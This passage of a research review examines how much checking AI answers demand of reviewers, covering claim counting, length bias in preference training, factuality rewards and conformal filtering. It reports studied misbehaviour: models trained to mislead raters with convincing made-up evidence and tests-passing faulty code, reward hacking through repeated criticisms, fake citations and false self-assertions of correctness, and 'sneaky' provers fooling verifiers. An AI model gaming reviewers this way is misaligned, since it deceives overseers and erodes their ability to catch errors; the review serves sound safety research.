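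Researchers rarely ask readers how many facts they want. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models made in each subject area, and *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. *K* therefore rises if the models all write more. Amatya and colleagues found that calculating *K* from a different group of models changed the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1, which is larger than most of the differences between the training methods they compared.

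### How reliable are the counts?

The same splitter can extract different claims from the same answer on different runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers also examined 300 of the items it had listed as claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

On the claims where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a reviewer using it has reason to recheck rejected claims before removing them. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 percentage points, because the article didn't mention many of the facts that the search had confirmed.

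Many claims were true but barely relevant to the question. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more general requests, excluding the model that answered in one sentence. These figures are upper limits, because the program that judged relevance also removed some relevant claims. An irrelevant true claim raises an answer's precision but gives the reviewer more to check.

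Machine counts are more dependable for comparing texts than for enforcing a limit. For their 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers count the claims in 198 messages. The average of their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the machine's, out of a maximum of 1. But a machine that always counted twice as many claims as people did would have a correlation of 1, even though it would report 20 claims in a message where people found ten. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from no claims to ten, which tends to give a higher correlation than messages of similar length would.

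Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gave error rates per claim and per answer. Compared with the older o3 model, GPT-5 with reasoning had a 65% lower share of claims with errors and 78% fewer answers with at least one major error. The two rates can differ greatly. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. To work out how much checking an answer requires, a reader would also need the number of claims per answer and the time each takes to check.

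### Do explanations help readers catch errors?

A claim count leaves out how easy the claims are to judge. Zhu and colleagues measure part of this, which they call *error verifiability*: how well a model's explanation lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They compare a rater's verdict on the bare answer with a verdict on the answer plus its explanation. Each answer belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it is right and whether the verdict on the bare answer was right. Their score is the average, across the groups, of how often raters who see the explanation reach the correct verdict:

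$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}}\right).$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The equal weights keep a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a rater is also right 90% of the time but gets a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of only 0.5.

The table shows the four groups for Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems. The raters were three AI models. Preference training adjusts a model to write answers more like those that raters preferred in earlier comparisons:

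| Answer | Verdict without explanation | Correct with explanation, before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted (TP) | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Right | Rejected (FN) | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | Rejected (TN) | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Wrong | Accepted (FP) | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Average, $v_{\text{bal}}$ | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Tulu's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% in this stage of training, but its remaining errors became harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations removed cues that had revealed which answers were wrong.

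Across two models and four tests, the overall score $v_{\text{bal}}$ rose after preference training in six of the eight combinations. But in all eight, raters became less likely to reject the wrong answers in the TN group and more likely to accept the right answers in the FN group. The new explanations seem to have made raters more willing to accept answers in general. For a reviewer looking for errors, the two rows for wrong answers matter more than the average.

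Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 university students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgments out of roughly 145 in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance. The students were already good at judging answers without explanations, which left less room for explanations to help.

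Two ways of rewriting explanations did raise $v_{\text{bal}}$, at least with AI raters. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrote it to point out doubtful steps. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 in all six combinations of model and test. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation had a visible note beside every claim that was wrong or that the checker couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086, again in all six combinations.

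Both methods added information that the original explanation lacked. Putting the same content into numbered steps or more formal language did not consistently help, and neither did making the least confident explanations sound less certain. The notes on factual claims are only as good as the model that writes them, and the reader has more text to read.

### Is length a usable proxy?

Length would be a convenient measure if it tracked errors or checking time, and it does give some idea of the number of errors for one model doing one kind of writing. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were accurate at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biographies have five times as many claims and nearly nine times as many errors. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of things other than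 people, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The researchers tested three possible reasons for the decline in accuracy. Early mistakes didn't spread far, since making the opening sentence false left later sentences about as accurate. Having more text before a passage didn't make it less accurate either. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so the model was probably running out of facts it could state reliably. If so, a shorter limit would mainly remove the claims that most need checking.

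Length is a much worse guide to the number of claims when the kind of writing varies. Song and colleagues counted 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories. The stories were the longest texts, at about 34 sentences each, and contained roughly one verifiable claim each.

Shortening an explanation also doesn't reliably make errors easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues had a model condense explanations by removing repetition and filler while keeping every step. On school arithmetic, this lowered the score $v_{\text{bal}}$ by between 0.058 and 0.080 for all three models they tested. On harder mathematics problems, they picked the shortest of five explanations, which lowered the score by 0.104 for one model and raised it by 0.051 for another.

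*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, examined how well one model can detect another's misbehaviour by reading its *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. Longer chains of thought were generally easier for the monitoring model to judge. They can contain more evidence, and a machine has time to read all of it. An official with half an hour may not, so a change that helps a machine monitor could make a person's job harder.

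### Timing the checks

Precision, F1@K and error verifiability don't measure how long a reviewer takes to check an answer. To compare directly how much checking an answer needs with how much a reviewer can do, researchers would have to time people while they check. These people should resemble the intended reviewers and have their usual sources and tools. The answers should contain errors the researchers already know about, so that they can distinguish a quick, accurate check from a hasty, wrong verdict.

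The students' test had several of these features. The website gave them at most four minutes to judge each answer and recorded how long they took. They spent an average of 27 minutes on about 17 answers, or roughly 96 seconds each, including rating their confidence. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy with and without explanations, but not time per judgment. An explanation that halved the checking time without changing accuracy would have been a large improvement for a busy reviewer.

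Time limits can also make the average checking time too low. Suppose a reviewer has up to ten minutes per claim, settles eight of ten claims in two minutes each, and is still unsure about the other two when time runs out. The average recorded time is 3.6 minutes, but the true average is higher by an unknown amount. Reporting that the reviewer settled 80% of the claims within ten minutes is more informative.

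Timing claims one at a time would also miss the time spent reading the answer and the time saved when several claims share a source. Researchers should therefore also give reviewers whole answers with a realistic deadline and measure the share of claims they settle correctly. If the official correctly settles six of the water report's 24 claims in half an hour, the share is 25%. The choice of splitter affects this share less than it affects a raw count, because a finer split usually increases both the number of claims settled and the total.

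For a first estimate of the average checking time, researchers could time 100 checks. If the times have a standard deviation about as large as their average, this sample gives the average to within roughly 20%. At four minutes each, the checks would take a reviewer less than seven hours. If a few claims each took an hour, the estimate would be much less certain, and the researchers would need to time many more checks.

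## Does ordinary training reward longer answers and hidden errors?

In ordinary training, the reward model learns which of two answers a rater picks, but not why the rater picked it or how long the answer would take to check.

Training on such picks could lead the model to use more words to make the same 24 claims in the water report, to make 40 claims, or to keep to 24 but present the false ones more convincingly. Extra words would take the official longer to read, and extra claims would take longer to check. If the false claims were more convincing, the official would find fewer of them in the same half hour of checking.

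### How a slight preference becomes a long answer

Most of the evidence concerns words. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed the preference for length through each stage of training, using small Llama models. One of their data sets, WebGPT, contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. The bias grew along the way:

1. People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs.
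2. The reward model learned from these choices. When it scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.
3. The language model learned to write answers that scored well. Their average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

A reward model gives each answer a score *R* and predicts the rater's choice from the difference:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

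Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would match that rate by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher. But the actual reward model learned little besides length. It was nearly undecided about most pairs, and its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. It predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, not much better than always picking the longer answer. The last stage of training then amplifies the bias, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding words is an easy way to raise it.

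To find out how much of the gain in score came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. They attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers:

| Training data | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens, before and after | Share of score gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human ratings | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 98% |
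| Stack Exchange, votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 47% |
| RLCD, AI-generated dialogues | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 73% |

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% after training with the real reward models. Any preference the judges had for length doesn't fully explain this result, because for WebGPT and the dialogues, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text, which won only 48% and 52% of the time.

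Balancing the training data can reduce the bias. When the researchers adjusted the Stack Exchange data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time. The same fix hardly worked on the dialogues, where the reward model still strongly favoured longer answers.

### Taking length out of a ranking

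Length also distorted the rankings that developers used to compare models. AlpacaEval, a popular ranking in 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model beat its own usual answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

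Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It fits the judge's choices with

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = q + \varphi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d,$$

where *q* is the difference in quality between the models, Δ is the difference in length and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The term *d* allows for the difficulty of the request, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less when the difference is already large. Setting Δ to zero gives the corrected win rate.

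Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. If we ignore *d*, *x* is 0.41, and length accounts for 0.38 of that. Correcting for length lowers the win rate to about 51%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. The ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge had favored longer answers more than people did. But people's votes depended on presentation too. When the site, now called Arena, controlled for length and style in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

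These corrections treat all extra words alike, so they can't distinguish padding from extra claims. They also change only the ranking, unless developers train models to do well on the corrected ranking.

### Has the trend reversed?

People still tended to choose longer answers in 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses votes by users of a chat service that offered models such as GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought to them.

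Many automated judges favour longer answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested AI judges in several languages, found that they favoured length by an average of 4.7 percentage points more than human raters did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o mini, an older model, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in recent reward models, including some trained to have no length bias. These are well below the 0.72 for WebGPT, but the tests differ, and some of the longer answers may have deserved their scores.

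Models vary widely in how much unnecessary text they write. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 requests that needed only a very short reply and measured the excess in characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise, with about 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 was also among the ten most concise, with 87. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation of 0.21 could be due to chance.

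Output on benchmark questions has grown much faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold a year for reasoning models. The figure for reasoning models probably includes working that reviewers seldom have to read. Some recent models are terse, but there is no clear sign of a general move towards brevity.

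In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers got longer. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained it without the penalty. They suggest that the model made up for the lost length by expressing more confidence, which the reward model also scored highly. A reviewer would have less to read but might find it harder to tell which claims were doubtful. They also reviewed 30 published fixes for reward biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of shifting it.

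### When the longer answer is better

Raters may also prefer longer answers because those answers are more complete. If one version of the water report covers only lead and another also covers bacteria and nitrates, a town that needs all three results should choose the longer one. Training that removed every preference for length would sometimes teach a model to leave out information people need.

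*Legal Research Bench* (2026) offers some support for this view. Among the AI models it tested on legal questions, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But the stronger models may simply have written more. GPT-5.5 ranked second in accuracy with some of the shortest answers, averaging about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the models' extra text was headings, discussion of undisputed points, and background and citation details that the question didn't require.

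Even a sensible preference for complete answers can overload a reviewer, because the rater doesn't have to check the answer before relying on it. A rater can reasonably prefer the water report with 24 claims to a version with seven, but the official has time to check only the shorter one.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen and colleagues, who found that raters accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained, measured missed errors rather than answer length. In one task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a story, along with its argument for that answer. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. In the other task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test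 cases.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only a few simple tests. These were the results before and after training:

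| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The raters also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and their time on the programs rose slightly after training, from 540 seconds to 558.

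The trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

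Of the training experiments covered here, this one comes closest to showing what happens when an answer needs more checking than its reviewer can do. Just reading the story would have taken about five times as long as the rater had. But the source was too long, not the list of claims. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show whether raters with half an hour would have caught the errors.

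### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training recipe described earlier.) They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it.

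Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing these problems. They gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story evidently mattered a great deal. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. They also found that the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

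Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long source either. They add that common training software often cuts off long texts. The first point is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should miss most of it. If that model can't find the right answer in the text it receives, it can learn little except how to sound right.

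The human results still show that people short of time can miss more errors after training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the model has the information it needs. In the corrected run, training with a reward model that had access to the story made the other model more accurate. That fits the idea that training goes wrong when the scorer can't check answers, but Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both models at once. A cleaner test would always give the story to the model being trained and vary how much of it the scorer sees.

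### Does the number of claims grow too?

Studies of ordinary training have mostly left the number of claims uncounted:

| Possible effect of training | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| More words | Singhal and colleagues |
| More claims | Hackenburg and colleagues, but only when selecting replies for persuasion |
| Errors that are harder to see | Wen and colleagues, with human raters; Zhu and colleagues, with AI raters |

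Longer answers often contain more claims. In an example from Borisov and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only "Jupiter" when asked for the largest planet in the solar system. Gemini 3 Pro added that Jupiter is a gas giant, gave its diameter, compared its mass with that of the other planets and estimated how many Earths would fit inside. Borisov and colleagues also describe a 2024 analysis in which Hu and others argued that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. If so, a reward model would learn to favour extra claims more than padding. But Hu's team estimated information from the statistics of the text and did not count claims.

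Training can also change the kind of claims a model makes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after preference training and found that the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On political questions, unverified claims became about 4% more common, and so did paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Vague weasel words increased by nearly 10%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favored vague statements and jargon more than people did. Vagueness may reduce the number of definite claims while making the rest harder to check.

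Invented citations can earn a reward too, because checking them is what *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". Developers could measure how preference training affects a model's claims with fairly little work, by saving its answers to the same requests before and after the training and running the same claim splitter on both sets.

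## Can a model be trained to stay within its reviewer's capacity?

In ordinary training, an answer's score doesn't depend on how long the answer would take to check. A developer could change that by subtracting a penalty. The formula below is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have trained a model with it:

$$\text{score} = Q - \lambda\,\max(0,\; L - T)$$

*Q* is the quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 10, *L* is its checking load in minutes, *T* is the reviewer's capacity in minutes, and λ is the number of points lost for each minute over capacity. Suppose *T* is 30 and λ is 0.05. If the water report with 24 claims has a quality of 8 and a load of 96 minutes, it scores 8 − 0.05 × 66 = 4.7. A version with seven claims, a quality of 7 and a load of 28 minutes is within the official's capacity, so it loses no points and scores 7.

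λ sets how much quality to give up to save time. If it were below about 0.015, the long report would score higher than the short one. The formula doesn't specify how the model should reduce the reviewer's load. If the long report's citations were as good as the best in the test by Onweller and colleagues, checking all 24 claims would take about 46 minutes, and the report would score 7.2, narrowly beating the short one.

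A developer who trains with such a formula needs a measure of quality, an estimate of how long a given reviewer takes to check each claim, and a figure for that reviewer's time. Researchers have built rewards for brevity, true claims and answers that a weaker checker can follow, but most were not designed for a particular reviewer.

### Penalties for length

A length penalty is the easiest part to build, because a program can count words. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for making long answers more accurate, includes a length penalty among its rewards to encourage concise, "information-dense" answers. But a dense answer, like the second passage about the Eiffel Tower, can take more time to check than a longer one.

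A length penalty can also decide which answers are reinforced. Many training algorithms compare several answers to the same request and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same quality mark, only the penalty separates them, and the shortest scores highest even if it isn't the best. In one training run in *OPD Before RL*, a grader eventually gave full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of groups. Many of those marks may have been undeserved. A keyword search flagged about three quarters of the answers for asserting that they were correct or met the checklist.

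Shorter answers can have other faults too, as Lamparth and colleagues found when a length penalty made their model overconfident.

### Rewards for true claims

Instead of counting words, a developer can reward a model for the share of its claims that are true. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this without paying people to check facts:

1. A small Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people.
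2. Two AI models calculated each biography's FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
3. For every pair of biographies of the same person, the researchers marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred.
4. They trained the model to make the preferred biographies more likely and the others less likely.

These were the average numbers of claims in biographies of people left out of the training:

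| Model | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 1, after | 14.8 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2, after | 17.1 | 2.0 | 19.1 |

After training, Llama 1 and Llama 2 both made far fewer false claims. The total number of claims fell for Llama 1 but rose for Llama 2, because the reward depended on the share of claims that were true and ignored how many there were. Llama 2's biographies would therefore take slightly longer to check than before. But a reviewer who had time to check only seven random claims in each biography would miss about 1.3 false claims per biography instead of 3.1.

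Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference source. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. For Llama 2, this cut false claims about as much and reduced total claims to 13.4, but the biographies had slightly fewer true claims than before training.

A preferred biography can still contain false sentences, and training on the whole text makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by learning only from the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false ones in the rejected answer.

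### When a model pads its answer with true claims

A model can raise its share of true claims by saying very little, or by adding safe facts that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent both. In the notation used earlier, where *n* is the number of claims and *S* the number supported, it is

$$R = \frac{S}{n+1} + a\,\ln(1+S) + b\,B.$$

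The first term is close to the share of claims that are true, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *a* and *b* set how strongly detail and the judge's preference affect the reward. With *a* at 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds about 0.07 to the reward.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. Another AI judge decided how often the new answers were better than the original model's:

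| Reward | True claims | False or unsupported | Total | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | n/a |
| Share true | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 43.5% |
| Share true, some detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 36.9% |
| Share true, judge | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 54.4% |
| Share true, judge, some detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 51.8% |
| Share true, judge, more detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 45.7% |

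Without the judge, the model learned to include accurate general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. A reviewer would spend time checking those facts without learning anything more about Wildes.

The researchers trained their main model using the share of true claims and the judge, with no reward for detail. At three minutes a claim, its answers would take about two hours to check, while the original model's would take two and a quarter hours. With the largest reward for detail, checking would take about three hours. Training a model for a reviewer who is short of time requires a reward that falls as the total number of claims grows, and none of these versions used one. The results come entirely from automated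 checkers and judges.

### Rewards for including only what is needed

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding a model for giving reviewers a manageable amount to check. A common reward measures the share of a checklist that an answer covers. It doesn't penalize extra sentences, so a model can earn more by writing more. The paper's version, called FORK, also measures what share of the answer's sentences are both correct and necessary.

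A grading model decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to points on the checklist. Each point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision (the share of sentences that are correct and necessary) and coverage, so an answer has to do well on both.

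Suppose the official needs seven facts about the water, and each version of the report states one claim per sentence, including those seven facts. With equal weights, FORK would give these scores:

| Version | Precision | Coverage | FORK | F1@7, from the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 claims | 7/7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 claims | 7/24 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 72 claims | 7/72 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.96 |

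FORK penalises unnecessary claims that F1@7 does not. In tests on medical questions, answers from a model trained only for coverage beat the original model's 10.6% of the time. Answers from a model trained with FORK won 68.0% of the time, covered about as much of the checklist and were much shorter. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons, and no one measured how long people took to check the answers.

Because FORK counts sentences, a model could still pack four claims into one sentence and increase the reviewer's work without adding a sentence. Splitting the credit can also discourage useful repetition. If three laboratories independently tested the water for lead, three sentences reporting their results would each get a third of the credit and might fall below the threshold, so the model might learn to report only one result.

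*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a model trained to criticise answers learned to game a similar reward. The reward at first measured how many of a human critic's points the model covered, and the model learned to write too many criticisms. When the researchers added precision to the reward and trained for longer, the model repeated identical criticisms until they told the scorer to look for repetition.

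### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes *conformal factuality*, a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's finished answers without changing the model. The user chooses how reliable the result should be, such as an 80% chance that every remaining claim is true.

GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims, and then writes five more answers to the same question. The system scores each claim by how many of those five answers repeat it, and removes any that fall below a cut-off.

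Setting the cut-off requires example answers whose claims people have already checked. Suppose there are 49. Each has a lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true, and the 40th lowest of these 49 values becomes the cut-off for new answers. If a new question is of the same kind as the examples, the value for its answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 50 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance, or 80%, of being no higher than the chosen cut-off, in which case every remaining claim is true.

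The number of claims lost depends on how reliable the original answers were and how well the scores pick out errors. About 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims, and raising that share to 80% meant removing about half the claims. For questions people typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. Mathematics problems needed only about 10% of claims removed for a similar gain. Mohri and Hashimoto used 50 questions of each kind and checked the claims themselves.

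Removing half the water report's claims would leave 12, which would take 48 minutes to check. That is still more than the official's half hour, but with an 80% guarantee the official would know before starting that the remaining claims probably contained no errors.

At high levels of reliability, the method can remove almost everything in an answer. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining answers often contained too little to be useful. The guarantee also failed when the example answers came from a different model, or when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the examples restored the reliability but left many more answers empty. A developer would therefore need new examples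 when the model or the type of question changes.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets separate cut-offs for different groups of answers to try to keep more claims at the same reliability. Groups with few checked examples get stricter cut-offs and lose more claims.

### Broad claims, hints and missing caveats

A model trained to meet a limit on claims could replace many specific claims with one broad one. "The town's water is safe" is a single claim, but the official might have to check all 24 measurements behind it to settle it. This is a reason to limit the checking load instead of the number of claims, because the broad claim would then count as 96 minutes of checking.

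Training needs an estimate of how long a reviewer would take to check the model's claims. Developers could train a second model to predict this from records of people checking claims. But the first model might learn to write claims that only look quick to check, perhaps by citing a page that contains nothing relevant. To catch this, developers would have to keep timing people as they check the first model's latest answers.

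A model can also avoid the penalty by making vague claims. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Kentucky, but it is safer to say that he was born in Kentucky, and safer still to say that he was born in the United States. The theory behind conformal factuality treats making claims less specific as a way to become more reliable, but this is a problem when the reader needs the missing detail. A completeness score like the one in FORK can penalise the model for omitting that detail if the checklist includes it.

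A model can also mislead by implication. Suppose a report includes the sentence "All 12 homes tested since March were within the legal limit for lead." This may be true, but many readers will take it to mean that the whole town is safe. A grader could ask a reader what they concluded from the report and add those conclusions to the list of claims to check. Grading would then take more work, and different readers might draw different conclusions.

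Leaving out a caveat also reduces the reviewer's load. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows that this can happen unintentionally. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes included a caveat that the name could refer to four people and that more information was needed. After filtering, only the entry for the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained. Every remaining claim may be true, but the reader no longer learns that the question was ambiguous.

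The water report might omit that a survey covered only homes built before 1940. This would save the official four minutes but could lead to the wrong decision. The quality score therefore has to deduct more points for a missing caveat than the model gains by leaving it out. Whoever writes the checklist also has to know that the caveat matters, which is hardest when the official most needs help.

### Training models to quote

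A model can make each claim quicker to check instead of making fewer claims. DeepMind's 2022 system GopherCite was an early attempt to train a model to do this. It searched the web and answered questions with an exact quotation from a page it had found. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from their choices which answers were plausible and well supported.

Human raters judged the model's answers plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions that people had typed into Google and 67% of questions asking for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. As with conformal factuality, part of the gain in reliability came from giving fewer answers.

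SelfCite, a 2025 method, trains models to cite passages in a document without using human ratings. It measures how much less likely the model is to write the same sentence when the cited passage is removed, and whether the sentence remains likely when the model is given only that passage. A citation scores well if the sentence depends on the cited passage and needs nothing else. This reward takes little compute to calculate, but it measures what the model relied on, which may not be what would convince a reader.

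*Verifiable by Construction* found that a quotation may match its source word for word without supporting the claim. A model that learns to quote well may also quote inaccurate pages as readily as accurate ones.

### Making solutions easier for a weaker checker

Mathematics problems often have no source to quote, so the reviewer has to follow the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained an OpenAI model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly. It learned to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with the original model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

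In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions for a much weaker one, the verifier. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

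The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they could judge them about as well as they could judge the original model's solutions.

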